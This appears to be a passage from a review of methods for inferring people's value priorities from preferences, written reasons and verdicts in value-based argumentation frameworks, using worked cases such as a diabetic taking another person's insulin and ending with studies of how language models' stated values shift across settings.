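In the second paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people largely agree about what serves each value (the grounding) but differ in how much weight they give it. Their algorithm learns one grounding for everyone and groups people who have similar weights. Each record contains two options, the person's overall preference between them, and a separate preference for each value. For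 example, someone could prefer the highway overall and judge it better for sustainability but worse for efficiency.

These answers are easier to collect than exact numbers because people only have to say which of two options is better, or that they are equal. Each simulated agent supplied 200 overall comparisons and 200 for each value, and the researchers kept half for testing. On a smaller version of the firefighter task, the algorithm predicted about 97% of overall preferences for 15 agents with five different sets of weights, but it usually found four groups instead of five.

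A second task involved a car that had to reach its destination while protecting pedestrians and avoiding bumpy roads. The algorithm sorted 28 agents, which had 14 sets of weights among them, into four to six groups. It predicted about 91% of their overall preferences but correctly identified the more comfortable option only 75% of the time. This is a reason to check the grounding of each value separately, since a model can predict overall preferences well even if it represents one value poorly.

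In some runs, two of the learned groups had different preferences but would act the same way. Watching what people do could never distinguish such groups, because they differ on options that neither would choose. Asking people to compare options they would reject can reveal these differences.

Both tasks again used simulated agents. The earlier paper *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* applied a related method to real choices between train journeys. That method also keeps each person's comparisons for a single value separate from their overall preferences. People don't all have to compare the same options, so the method is practical for a survey where each participant answers only some of the questions.

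### Telling values apart from mistakes

The logistic model assumes that people's mistakes are random. Real mistakes can be systematic, and then collecting more choices doesn't help.

Suppose a woman gives politeness twice the weight of comfort but notices only half of a loss of politeness that comes gradually over several years. She behaves exactly like someone who weights the two equally and sees the whole loss. If social media raises comfort by 1.5 and lowers politeness by 1, both people will tend to accept it, although by her own weights she should refuse. A researcher who assumes that she sees the effects correctly will estimate the ratio of her politeness weight to her comfort weight as 1 instead of 2, even after a thousand answers.

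Mindermann and Armstrong make a general form of this objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treat behaviour as the product of what a person wants and a "planner" that turns those wants into actions, with whatever biases the person has. Many combinations of wants and planner produce the same behaviour. Someone who always chooses the ruder option may want rudeness and choose well, or may want politeness and consistently choose badly. The choices alone don't rule out the second explanation; we reject it because of other things we know about people.

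Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this doesn't work for inferring a person's wants and biases from behaviour. A reasonable account of these is complicated, and much simpler accounts fit the same behaviour, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong ones. They accept that economists can often treat people as rational without large errors, but point out that a person who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

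*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the problem and suggests that we could solve it if we knew how a person departs from perfect rationality, because we could combine that with their behaviour to work out what they want. In the example above, a researcher who knew that the woman notices only half of the loss could double the estimated weight for politeness to get the right ratio.

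Liscio and colleagues cite this objection as one reason for adding written explanations to choices. An explanation can provide evidence about the planner that the choice doesn't. If the woman writes that she doesn't expect people to become much ruder, the researcher can see that she may have underestimated the loss. If she writes that the convenience is worth some rudeness, her choice is more likely to reflect her priorities.

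This reply helps in practice, but it doesn't refute the objection. Writing a reason is also a behavior, and people can be wrong about their own motives or invent a respectable reason after choosing. Researchers therefore have to assume that the explanations are at least partly honest and accurate, but participants can help them check this assumption. Liscio and colleagues propose showing participants any conflict between their choices and reasons, and letting them change a choice or explain it further. If the woman reverses her decision once she sees the full loss, her original choice looks more like a mistake. If she stands by it, the lower weight for politeness becomes more plausible.

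### What to record in a new collection

A researcher with a labelled collection of arguments can sort it by stance to decide which values to ask about. If the records don't identify the writers, as in Webis-ArgValues-22, the researcher has to ask new participants.

The table shows one possible format for each record, using the example of a town considering whether to require real names on its online forum.

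| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A code that links all of one person's answers | P017 |
| Options | Everything on offer, including the option of changing nothing | Require real names; keep the forum anonymous |
| Effects | The person's own estimate of how the options differ on each value | Real names: politeness +2, privacy −1 |
| Choice | The option chosen, or "equal" or "can't say" | Require real names |
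| Reason | The person's own words, with value labels and directions stored separately | "Some people will stop asking about their health, but the abuse is worse." Politeness served, privacy set back |
| Direct comparison | The answer when one effect changes | If politeness improves by only 1: keep the forum anonymous |

The format extends the records that Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues used, which hold an overall preference and one preference per value. It adds the sizes of the effects, because the weights depend on them. It also adds the person's reason, because it can show when they have misunderstood an effect or considered something that isn't on the list.

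The effects scale needs a description for each point, such as "−1: a few people stop posting about private matters". Otherwise, two people could use the same number for very different losses. It is better to ask about effects before asking for a choice, since people who have already chosen may adjust their estimates to justify their choice. A blank answer should stay blank, because recording it as zero would mean that the person expects no effect.

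A researcher needs at least four well-chosen comparisons from each person to estimate the relative weights of five values, because those weights have four independent ratios. Allowing for inconsistent answers takes many more. The options should vary so that no two values always rise and fall together. Repeating a few questions later in the survey shows how consistent each person is. Presenting the options in a random order prevents a habit of choosing the first one from looking like a preference.

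In the example, P017 accepts the loss of privacy when politeness improves by 2 but not when it improves by 1. On these scales, P017 therefore gives privacy at least as much weight as politeness, and possibly up to twice as much. Someone who saw only the original choice, or only the reason, would probably have concluded that P017 ranked politeness above privacy.

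## Adding attacks and verdicts: value-based argumentation frameworks

People judge arguments as well as options. After reading a dispute, someone can give a verdict, an all-things-considered judgement on which arguments should prevail. This verdict may depend on how they rank the values behind the arguments. To infer the ranking from the verdict, a researcher needs a theory of how values affect which arguments prevail, and value-based argumentation, a branch of AI research, offers one.

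### Arguments, attacks and audiences

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed describing a dispute as a graph. Each point is an argument, and each arrow is an attack, which means that accepting the first argument is a reason to reject the second. The content of the arguments plays no further part. A simple procedure finds the ones that stand:

1. Accept an argument if you have rejected all of its attackers. An argument with no attackers qualifies at once.
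2. Reject an argument if you have accepted one of its attackers.
3. Repeat until neither step applies.

If X attacks Y and Y attacks Z, you accept X, reject Y and then accept Z, so X has defended Z. If two arguments attack only each other, the procedure stops without deciding between them.

In Dung's framework, an argument cannot be accepted if an accepted argument attacks it. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon points out that moral and legal arguments often survive such attacks. One person wants a higher income tax because it promotes equality, and another opposes it because enterprise deserves a reward. Neither is likely to concede. The first can even agree that enterprise deserves a reward, but not at the expense of equality.

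His value-based argumentation framework adds a list of values, an assignment of exactly one value to each argument, and an audience. An audience is an ordering of the values, standing for a person or group that holds it. One rule links the values to the attacks:

*X's attack on Y succeeds unless the audience ranks Y's value above X's.*

An attack therefore succeeds if the two arguments share a value or the audience ranks their values equally. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest applying this rule by deleting the attacks that fail for an audience and treating what remains as one of Dung's graphs. This settles many disputes that Dung's procedure leaves open, because when two arguments attack each other and the audience ranks one argument's value above the other's, only one attack remains.

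An argument is subjectively acceptable if at least one audience accepts it, and objectively acceptable if every audience does. The place in the graph of an argument that is objectively acceptable in this technical sense ensures that it is accepted however people rank the values, but it may still be false or foolish.

### The insulin case

Philosophers and lawyers have long discussed a case about a diabetic who takes someone else's insulin. In the version in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength*, Martina has lost her insulin in an accident that wasn't her fault and is about to fall into a coma. She runs to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, but Carla is out. Four arguments follow:

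- A: Martina can go in and use Carla's insulin, because her life depends on it. (Life)
- B: She can't, because that infringes Carla's property. (Property)
- C: She can if she replaces the insulin after the emergency. (Property)
- D: She can, and she doesn't have to replace it, because she could take it to save her life even if she were too poor to pay. (Life)

D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. The table applies the rule to each attack for the three possible audiences.

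| Attack | Life first | Property first | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (life) on C (property) | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| C (property) on B (property) | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B (property) on A (life) | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Accepted arguments | A, B, D | A, C, D | B, D |

Nothing attacks D, so every audience accepts it. An audience that puts life first accepts A because B's attack on A fails, even though D defeats C and so leaves B undefeated. An audience that puts property first also accepts A, but because C survives D's attack and defeats B, the only argument that attacks A. If the values are equal, every attack succeeds, so D defeats C, which leaves B to defeat A.

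The first result looks odd because A is an argument that Martina can take the insulin and B is an argument that she can't. As in the tax example, the audience accepts B as a fair point but thinks A outweighs it. Asking people which arguments "win" may therefore produce different answers from asking which are good reasons.

Someone who accepts D reveals nothing about their priorities, and accepting A shows only that they don't rank the two values equally. Accepting C implies that property comes first, while rejecting it implies that life comes first or that the values are equal. The verdict on B should always be the opposite of the verdict on C, because C is B's only attacker and shares its value. Asking about both B and C helps to catch mistakes but doesn't narrow down the ordering further. Verdicts on A and C are enough to tell all three audiences apart.

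Whether A is objectively acceptable depends on whether an audience may rank two values equally. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) considers only audiences that rank all values without ties, and by that definition both A and D are objectively acceptable. If ties are allowed, only D is.

A single extra argument can change which verdicts are informative. Bench-Capon also analyses a six-argument version of the case, in which one argument is that taking the insulin endangers Carla's life. An audience that puts life first accepts this argument and three others, while an audience that puts property first accepts only the other three, so only the verdict on the danger to Carla distinguishes them. If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin, that argument no longer applies. The two audiences then accept entirely different arguments,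 so a verdict on any of the remaining five reveals which value comes first.

### Working back from verdicts to an ordering

A researcher who wants priorities has to solve the inverse problem: given the graph, the value of each argument and a person's verdicts, which orderings fit? If the person gives a verdict on every argument, each one has a simple consequence:

- If they accept both an argument and its attacker, the attack must have failed, so they rank the argument's value above its attacker's.
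- If they reject an argument, some attacker they accept must have succeeded, so they don't rank the argument's value above that attacker's.
- If they accept an argument and reject its attacker, that pair reveals nothing.

Suppose someone accepts A, B and D and rejects C. B attacks A and they accept both, so they rank life above property. Rejecting C is consistent with this ranking, because its accepted attacker D promotes life. If they instead accept only B and D, rejecting A means that they don't rank life above property, and rejecting C means that they don't rank property above life, so they must rank the two values equally.

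Four yes/no verdicts can form 16 patterns, but only three of these fit any ordering of the values. For example, no ordering allows a person to accept all four arguments, because C attacks B and has the same value. Accepting A and C while rejecting B and D also fits no ordering, because rejecting D requires an accepted argument that attacks it, and the graph contains none. Yet when researchers tried the case on students, the students chose A and C more often than any other pair.

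A misfit doesn't show what went wrong. The person may have in mind an argument against D that nobody wrote down, such as that Carla might need the insulin herself. They may link C to a different value, or they may have answered carelessly.

Legal researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe systems that derive value preferences from past cases and apply them to new ones. In an 1805 case from New York, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court decided for Pierson because Post had never possessed the fox, while the minority argued that hunting vermin is useful and deserves protection, so we can tell from the decision which argument prevailed. An English case from 1707 is harder to interpret. Keeble lured ducks to a pond he rented, and a rival scared them away out of malice. Keeble won, but researchers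 disagree about whether he won because his work was economically valuable or because he was on his own land. These reasons appeal to different values, so we can't tell from the verdict how the court ranked them.

Trying every ordering is impractical with more than a few values. Five values have 120 strict orderings, ten have about 3.6 million, and the 19 values in ValueEval'24 have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Even for a single argument, deciding whether any ordering would make it acceptable is NP-complete. A proposed ordering is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly for every graph.

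Kim and colleagues found that a fast method exists for some types of graph. In one type, no value belongs to more than two arguments, and the arguments divide into two groups with attacks only between the groups. Arguments for and against a proposal might divide this way, but in a labelled corpus a common value such as security belongs to far more than two arguments.

The number of orderings also sets a minimum for how many verdicts to collect. Six yes/no answers have only 64 possible patterns, so distinguishing all 120 orderings of five values takes at least seven answers, and more if some are uninformative.

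### Preferences over arguments

Most work on the inverse problem concerns preferences over arguments rather than values. Someone may find the safety argument for seat belts stronger than the liberty argument against them, but find the liberty argument against a book ban stronger than the safety argument for it. They can rank these four arguments consistently, but no single ordering of safety and liberty fits both comparisons. One argument may also be stronger than another because it has better evidence or more at stake. An ordering of values would also show where a new argument belongs, which a ranking of existing arguments doesn't.

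*An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2024) presents an algorithm that lists the preferences over arguments that would lead someone to accept a given set of them. One of its examples has five arguments, renamed here to avoid confusion with the insulin case. V and X both attack W, X and Y attack each other, and Y attacks Z. Suppose someone accepts V, X and Z.

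| Pair | Relation | What the algorithm allows |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | They attack each other, and the person accepts only X | X above Y |
| V and W | V attacks W, and the person rejects W | V above W, or equal |
| X and W | X attacks W, and the person rejects W | X above W, or equal |
| Z and Y | Y attacks Z, but X defends Z | Any order |

This gives 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible sets of preferences. If the person had accepted V and Y instead, there would be four. A verdict on all five arguments therefore settles only one comparison, that X ranks above Y.

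Even these 12 sets are not all of the solutions. V and X both attack W, and one successful attack is enough to reject it, so W could rank above X as long as it doesn't also rank above V. Counting such cases gives 24 sets. Mahesar and colleagues offer a proof that their algorithm finds every solution, but the example suggests that it doesn't. Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of a 2018 version of the method in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*.

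The number of solutions can grow exponentially with the number of arguments. Twenty more attacks like the one from V to W, each on a different argument, would multiply the total by more than a million. Mahesar and colleagues therefore also provide a faster algorithm that returns one set, choosing at random wherever the verdicts allow several options. Its output fits the verdicts, but much of it may be random, so it is not a reliable description of what the person prefers. It is safer to report only the comparisons that hold in every solution, such as X above Y.

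### When an attack fails

Zaninotto and colleagues ask a simpler question: does any preference over the arguments fit the verdicts? They compare four rules for what happens when someone prefers an argument to its attacker:

- Under removal, the attack disappears. Bench-Capon's framework works this way.
- Under reversal, the preferred argument attacks its attacker instead.
- A third rule removes the weaker of two mutual attacks but leaves one-way attacks alone.
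- A fourth treats mutual attacks in the same way but turns a one-way attack into a mutual one.

Zaninotto and colleagues prove that, for all four rules, a computer can answer the question in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows as a fixed power of the size of the graph rather than exponentially. This doesn't conflict with the NP-complete result above, because that result concerns orderings of values and a verdict on just one argument, while they require every argument to be labelled accepted, rejected or undecided.

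Under the third rule, whenever some preference fits a person's verdicts, those verdicts also make sense with no preferences at all, so a fit is no evidence that the person prefers anything.

The choice of rule can also change what a verdict implies. The table applies removal and reversal to the insulin case, with each argument ranked by its value.

| | Life first | Property first | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
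| Accepted under removal | A, B, D | A, C, D | B, D |
| Accepted under reversal | A, D | A, C | B, D |

Under reversal, an audience that puts property first accepts A and C and rejects B and D, a pattern that no ordering could explain under removal. Rejecting D now implies that property comes first, while the verdict on B no longer separates the two strict orderings. The accepted sets also make more sense as advice to Martina. An audience that puts life first concludes that she can take the insulin without replacing it, and one that puts property first concludes that she can take it if she replaces it.

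A researcher therefore needs to know which rule people follow, and Zaninotto and colleagues leave that question to studies with human participants. Their test also requires an exact match, so one careless answer could make a person's verdicts fit no preference. They suggest developing a version that tolerates a few mismatches.

Comparing several people can provide a further check. Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, start with one graph per person, showing the attacks that person considers effective. They ask whether a single set of attacks and a single assignment of values to arguments could explain all the graphs, with people differing only in how they rank the values.

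In the insulin case, suppose one person dismisses B's attack on A and another dismisses D's attack on C. The assignment above explains both if the first person ranks life above property and the second ranks property above life. It can't explain a third person who dismisses C's attack on B, because B and C share a value. We could give B its own value, but a researcher who explains every misfit by adding a value can predict very little.

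### When an argument has several values

Bench-Capon's framework gives each argument exactly one value, but most arguments in the Webis datasets have several. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength* describes two ways to adapt the framework.

The first could be called any-value defeat. An attack fails if the target promotes at least one value that the audience ranks above all of the attacker's values. For an audience that ranks every value, this means comparing only the highest value on each side.

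Suppose someone argues for reopening schools in an epidemic because children would learn more and parents could go back to work. This argument is labeled with achievement and wealth. An opponent attacks it by arguing that infections would rise, and this attack is labeled with health. If a reader accepts both arguments, they rank achievement or wealth above health, but we can't tell which. If they accept only the attack, they rank health at least as high as both achievement and wealth.

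Under this rule, an extra label can make an argument stronger but never weaker. That is a problem for labels like those in the Webis datasets, which record that a speaker *might* use a value. One doubtful label for a value that the reader ranks highly could decide whether an attack succeeds.

The second adaptation replaces the ordering with numbers:

strength of an argument = sum over all values of (how far the argument promotes the value × the value's importance)

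An attack then succeeds unless the target is stronger than the attacker. Suppose a reader assigns an importance of 2 to achievement, 2 to wealth and 3 to health, and each argument promotes its values by 1.

| | Reopen the schools | Infections would rise |
|---|---|---|
| Highest importance among its values | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of promotion × importance | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 |

The attack succeeds under any-value defeat, because health is the highest value. It fails when we add up the strengths, because two lesser values together outweigh health.

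Adding up strengths seems closer to how people weigh several considerations, but unlike a simple ordering, it requires the researcher to find out how much weight the reader gives each value and how far each argument promotes it. For example, if the rise in infections would affect health by 2 instead of 1, the attacker's strength becomes 6 and the attack succeeds. A verdict again gives only an inequality. Assuming equal effects, someone who accepts both arguments reveals that achievement and wealth together count for more than health.

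Setting every effect to 1 makes the sum easy to calculate but favours arguments with many labels. An argument with five labels would usually beat an argument with one, even if its writer cared about only one of the five.

### What a labelled corpus lacks

A corpus such as Webis-ArgValues-22 provides the arguments and their values, but a researcher would have to add three kinds of information to use it with these methods.

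| Missing | Who provides it | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Annotators, for pairs of arguments on the same topic | Is accepting one a reason to reject the other? |
| Direction | Annotators, for each pair in conflict | Does the first attack the second, the reverse, or both? |
| Verdicts | Each person whose priorities we want to know | Do you accept this argument, reject it, or can't you decide? |

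Finding the attacks would take the most work. Seventy arguments on one topic form 2,415 pairs. If three annotators each spend ten seconds on every pair, a single topic takes about 20 hours of their combined time.

Assigning attacks by stance saves time. Every argument for a proposal is assumed to attack every argument against it, and the reverse. But if the person's highest value appears on only one side of such a graph, the arguments with that value defeat the whole opposing side, and every argument on their own side stands. The verdicts then show only which side has the highest value, not how the person ranks the others.

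Checking only pairs with opposite stances would also miss important attacks. In the insulin case, C and D both support the claim that Martina can take the insulin, but they conflict on whether she must replace it. Without D's attack on C, every audience would accept A, C and D, so we couldn't tell from anyone's verdicts which value they put first.

The direction of an attack is often a matter of interpretation. Bench-Capon has drawn the insulin case in different ways, including a three-argument version in which A attacks C, C attacks B and B attacks A. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength* quotes his example of two arguments about Kerry, that she can fly because she is a bird and that she can't fly because she is a kiwi. Logically, each attacks the other because their conclusions are contradictory, but most readers would say that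 only the second attacks the first. He allows himself to draw a one-way attack when the arguments are clearly meant that way, but annotators would need a more definite rule.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme for arguments about actions could help annotators identify attacks between arguments. In their scheme, a full argument states the circumstances, the action, its result, the goal this achieves and the value the goal promotes. They list 17 critical questions that an opponent can raise, such as whether the action would have the stated result, whether another action would achieve the same goal, and whether a side effect would set back some other value. An annotator could mark an attack when someone uses one argument to raise such a question about another, and record the question.

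Recording the question would also separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. If someone shows that Carla moved away last year and left no insulin behind, A fails however much we value life. Researchers usually give factual arguments the value "truth" and rank it first for every audience. If annotators instead gave the factual objection a label such as "property", someone who rejected A because of that objection would appear to rank property above life.

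Verdicts are quicker to collect than attacks, but they have to come from the people whose priorities we want to know. Once the graph exists, a researcher can work out which verdicts would differ between orderings and ask only about those. In the insulin case, this means asking about A and C, with B as a check on consistency. Participants should be able to add a missing argument or say that they don't see one argument as attacking another, because an ordering inferred from a graph they disagree with may not be theirs.

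### Arguing about the ordering itself

The framework takes an audience's ordering as given, but people argue about orderings too. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, use an extended framework in which an argument can attack an attack. In their example, the BBC forecasts sunshine and CNN forecasts rain, so the two forecasts attack each other. Someone says that the BBC is more trustworthy, which blocks CNN's attack on the BBC's forecast. Someone else replies that statistics show CNN to be more accurate, and that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. The statistical comparison prevails, so the dispute ends in favour of rain.

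Values fit into the same structure. In the insulin case, "life matters more than property" is an argument that blocks B's attack on A, and "property matters more than life" blocks D's attack on C. The two claims attack each other, and further arguments can decide between them. The structure can therefore represent sentences such as "equality matters more than tradition", which state a priority outright and which value labels can't represent. Five values need 20 such claims, one for each ordered pair, and 19 values need 342. That is manageable, unlike adding a separate argument for every complete ordering.

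Modgil and Bench-Capon also cite the philosopher John Searle's view that people more often arrive at an ordering of values through practical reasoning than start with one. If he is right, a person's verdicts at the end of a debate may reveal priorities formed during it. A researcher could test this by asking for verdicts before and after the debate.

What people say in a debate can also overstate their commitments. In the three-argument version of the insulin case, A stands whether life or property ranks higher. Modgil and Bench-Capon describe earlier dialogue games (formal rules for debates) in which a player defending A had to claim that one value outranks the other. Anyone reading the record would conclude that the player held this priority, although the defence didn't require it. Their own game lets the player withdraw the claim and defend A without ranking the values.

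Some claims about priorities hold only in certain contexts, such as "safety matters more than freedom in a pandemic". In the extended framework, the argument that the pandemic is over could attack this claim, and the opposite ordering could then apply. Studying such priorities requires verdicts from each context, but fitting a separate ordering to each one removes a useful check. If verdicts from two contexts contradict each other, no single ordering fits them all, but two separate orderings can always accommodate the contradiction.

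Bench-Capon's framework may also make priorities look more dependent on context than they are. It has no effect sizes, so if someone rejects a restriction in normal times but accepts it in a pandemic, the researcher has to conclude that the person's ordering of values changed, even if only the amount of safety at stake did, as in the earlier pandemic example. The version that adds up strengths can represent that case because it separates a value's importance from the size of the effect. Researchers could ask people how much safety they expect from the restriction in each context, then check whether one set of weights explains both verdicts before concluding that priorities shifted.

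## Testing whether recovered priorities hold

An ordering of values can fit everything a person has said and still be wrong. A researcher can test it by using it to predict something new, such as the person's verdict on another argument or their answer in a different setting. Even an ordering that predicts well may be hard for an AI system to use, because the system will have to handle conflicts that nobody asked about and people who disagree.

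### Do priorities predict verdicts?

*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, published in *Argument & Computation*, reports four experiments with students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina. In the first two, students judged which arguments win in the insulin case. In the third, they judged a dispute about a criminal trial. The researchers also asked each student how important the two values at stake were, then tried to predict the students' judgments in two ways.

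The first method applied Bench-Capon's full framework to each student's own view of which arguments defeat which and which values each argument promotes. The second ignored attacks and predicted that students accept the arguments that promote their preferred value.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 64 | 62 | 56 |
| How they reported their priorities | Compared the two values | Rated each value from 1 to 10 | Compared the two values |
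| Correct predictions, full framework | 69.6% | 69.4% | 49.1% |
| Correct predictions, value preference alone | 71.9% | 62.9% | 59.8% |
| Correct if everyone gets the most common verdicts | about 75% | about 74% | about 59% |

The last row was calculated from the published acceptance rates and is not in the paper. It assumes that the researchers scored each argument separately, as they seem to have done, judging by their figures. In the first experiment, 59% of students accepted A, 25% accepted B, 67% accepted C and 1% accepted D. Predicting that everyone accepts A and C and rejects B and D is therefore right for 59%, 75%, 67% and 99% of students, an average of 75%.

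This guess uses nothing about the individual student, yet neither method clearly beats it in any of the three experiments. The comparison is a little unfair to the methods, because the guess takes the most common verdicts from the results themselves. But it shows that a score such as 70% means little on its own. Most students rejected B and D whatever their priorities, so a method can score well by getting those two right.

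The framework and value preference alone did about equally well in the first experiment, given the uncertainty in both figures. In the second, the framework did about as well as before, but value preference alone dropped by nine points.

The researchers suggest that the drop came from asking students to rate each value separately. Someone who gives life a 10 and property a 9 may not have compared the two, and psychologists have found that preferences inferred from separate ratings can be the opposite of people's direct choices. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the students were different people and the researchers had also changed how they marked the values in each argument. The change in marking had a large effect of its own, raising the share who linked D with life alone from 11% to 69%.

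The two scores also cover slightly different groups of students. The framework allows only one value per argument, so in the second experiment its score covers the 45 students who saw no argument as promoting both values.

### A verdict that the framework doesn't expect

The third experiment used a simpler dispute. Argument A is that X should be convicted because the evidence shows he was responsible for the crime. Argument B is that the evidence is illegal, so the court can't use it to convict him. Most students agreed that B attacks A (70%), that A promotes the value of evidence (84%) and that B promotes legality (71%). Few thought that A attacks B (18%).

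Under Bench-Capon's rule, every audience should accept B, because nothing attacks it. A student who ranks evidence above legality should accept A as well. But only 27% of students accepted B alone, and another 14% accepted both. Of the nine students who ranked evidence first and linked both arguments with the expected values, eight accepted A and rejected B.

No ordering of the values fits that verdict under the removal rule. A researcher working backwards from the verdict would have concluded that these eight students had no consistent priorities, although they had just stated an ordering and acted on it. Under the reversal rule, where a preferred argument attacks its attacker, the same verdict correctly shows that they put evidence first.

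Zaninotto and colleagues had left the question of which rule people follow to experiments. This experiment favours reversal, and the Argentine researchers suggest modelling the conflict as a reversed attack. They also point out that students might have seen the two arguments as attacking each other but misunderstood the question about attacks, which would produce the same verdicts.

Value preference predicted less well for students who put legality first. Eight of these students linked the arguments with the expected values, but only four of the eight accepted B alone. The researchers speculate that some students named legality because it is the proper answer under the rule of law, though they actually favored another value. If so, the predictions failed because the stated priorities were inaccurate, which is a problem for any test that uses people's own rankings as the standard.

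### When someone reframes the case

The fourth experiment tested whether the same person gives the same priorities when the conclusion changes. Each of the 74 students judged two versions of a trial. In one, the first argument is that X should be acquitted because a piece of evidence shows he wasn't responsible. The second is that another piece of evidence shows he was, and the third is that this other piece is illegal. The other version swaps guilt and innocence but keeps the same structure and values. Students rated the importance of evidence and legality from 1 to 5 after each version.

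About 14% of the students who saw the acquittal version first (5 of 35) changed the importance of at least one value between the versions, as did about 20% of those who saw the conviction version first (8 of 39). The paper also reports that around 20% of each group changed how the two values compared, mostly by moving between a tie and a preference. That is about seven students in the acquittal-first group, so they can't all be among the five, even though changing how two ratings compare requires changing at least one of them. If the two counts describe separate students, the share of that group who changed a rating is higher than 14%.

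The changes tended to strengthen whichever argument favoured the accused. The researchers connect this with the similar leniency found in studies of mock juries, but the counts are too small to show much about the direction of the changes. A more basic problem is that no students judged the same version twice. People rating two values on a five-point scale sometimes give a different number the second time for no particular reason, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the framing.

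Students' choices of argument were also not very stable. Between 57% and 59% of students chose the argument in the same position in both versions. Value preference alone predicted the choices in 77% of cases for one group and 64% for the other. The full framework never predicted a student's exact choice, but this is a harsh test because the framework always predicts two winning arguments and most students named just one. If choosing either predicted argument counts as a success, the framework succeeded about 35% of the time.

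### Working backwards from the commonest verdict

The insulin experiment also allows a direct test of backward inference, because students gave both a verdict and a ranking. The most common verdict, chosen by 20 of the 64 students, was to accept A and C, meaning that Martina can take the insulin and should replace it.

The researchers did not try to recover an ordering from it, but the calculation is simple. The table compares this verdict with the verdict each ordering produces under Bench-Capon's rule.

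| Ordering | Accepted arguments | Verdicts that differ from "A and C" | Accepted arguments if we leave out D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life first | A, B, D | 3 | A, C |
| Property first | A, C, D | 1 | A, C |
| Equal | B, D | 4 | A, C |

No ordering fits exactly, but "property first" comes closest, with one mismatch. Anyone who allowed for one careless answer would wrongly conclude that these 20 students put property above life. When the researchers asked them directly, 60% said that life is more important and 40% said that the two are equally important.

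The reversal rule makes the mistake worse, because under it an audience that puts property first accepts exactly A and C. The wrong ordering then fits perfectly, and the researcher has no sign of the error. The same rule gave the right answer in the criminal trial, so choosing a better rule for attacks isn't enough.

The problem is that only one student in the experiment accepted D, the argument that Martina needn't replace the insulin. D is the only argument that attacks C. Without it, every ordering leads to "A and C", as the last column shows, so we can't infer anything about priorities from that verdict.

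The second experiment suggests why students ignored D. The researchers invited them to add a missing argument, and 19 wrote one or left a comment. Eleven of the 19 objected to D or argued that Martina must replace the insulin. One student pointed out that Carla's life would be in danger if she also ran out. Students who had that objection in mind were judging a different dispute from the one in the graph.

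The labels caused a second problem. Bench-Capon assigns C to property because C is the argument that Martina should compensate Carla for her loss. Only one of the 64 students in the first experiment linked C with property alone, while 38% linked it with life alone, 31% with both and 30% with neither. Treating acceptance of C as support for property therefore relied on a label that almost no student shared.

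Leaving out D is an after-the-fact repair and doesn't confirm anyone's priorities. A researcher could have known in advance that D is acceptable under every ordering of the values. A verdict that is the same under every ordering can't help rank the values, but it is a good check on the graph. If nearly everyone rejects an argument that is acceptable under every ordering, the graph is missing something, and the researcher should fix it before inferring any priorities.

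### Do priorities survive a change of setting?

Reframing a trial is a small change. Researchers have tested larger changes on language models because they can give the same model thousands of dilemmas in several formats. The results are about the priorities that models express, which may have little in common with how people behave.

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared ten models' questionnaire answers with their responses to concrete conflicts. Tradition and conformity moved in opposite directions. Self-direction rose in eight models and power fell in nine, with average changes across all ten of 0.65 and 0.38 points. For each value, about eight of the ten models moved in the same direction. Random variation would not produce so much agreement, so something about the setting must affect the responses. The sizes of these changes need careful interpretation because Zhang and colleagues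 measure each value relative to the model's own average, so a rise in one value forces a fall in at least one other.

The same conflicts were also tested under pressure, with a prompt that warned that delay would cause a systemic failure and required an immediate choice without compromise. Security then rose and hedonism fell in all ten models. Tradition fell in nine, although it had risen in every model in the move from questionnaire to conflict.

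In a further test, models had to criticise a value. All ten still endorsed self-direction on balance, even though most gave it a lower priority under pressure. So how firmly a model defends a value in discussion is a poor guide to whether it will choose that value when forced to pick between values.

Changing the form of the question can have a similar effect. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) asked language models questions about responsible AI from an earlier survey of the US public and AI practitioners. When eight models chose the five most important values from a list of 12, they included safety in 98% of runs and usually left out performance. When they rated seven values for specific applications in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming, performance came first and safety second from last.

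This reversal need not be a contradiction. Safety matters a great deal in AI generally but little in software that predicts which playlists will succeed, and three of the four applications were outside medicine. A ranking made in the abstract may reflect high stakes that most cases lack. Yamani and colleagues also had the eight models rank software requirements that embody the values, and report that these rankings were inconsistent with the values the models had ranked highest. They had chosen these models for their consistent answers, so random variation is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

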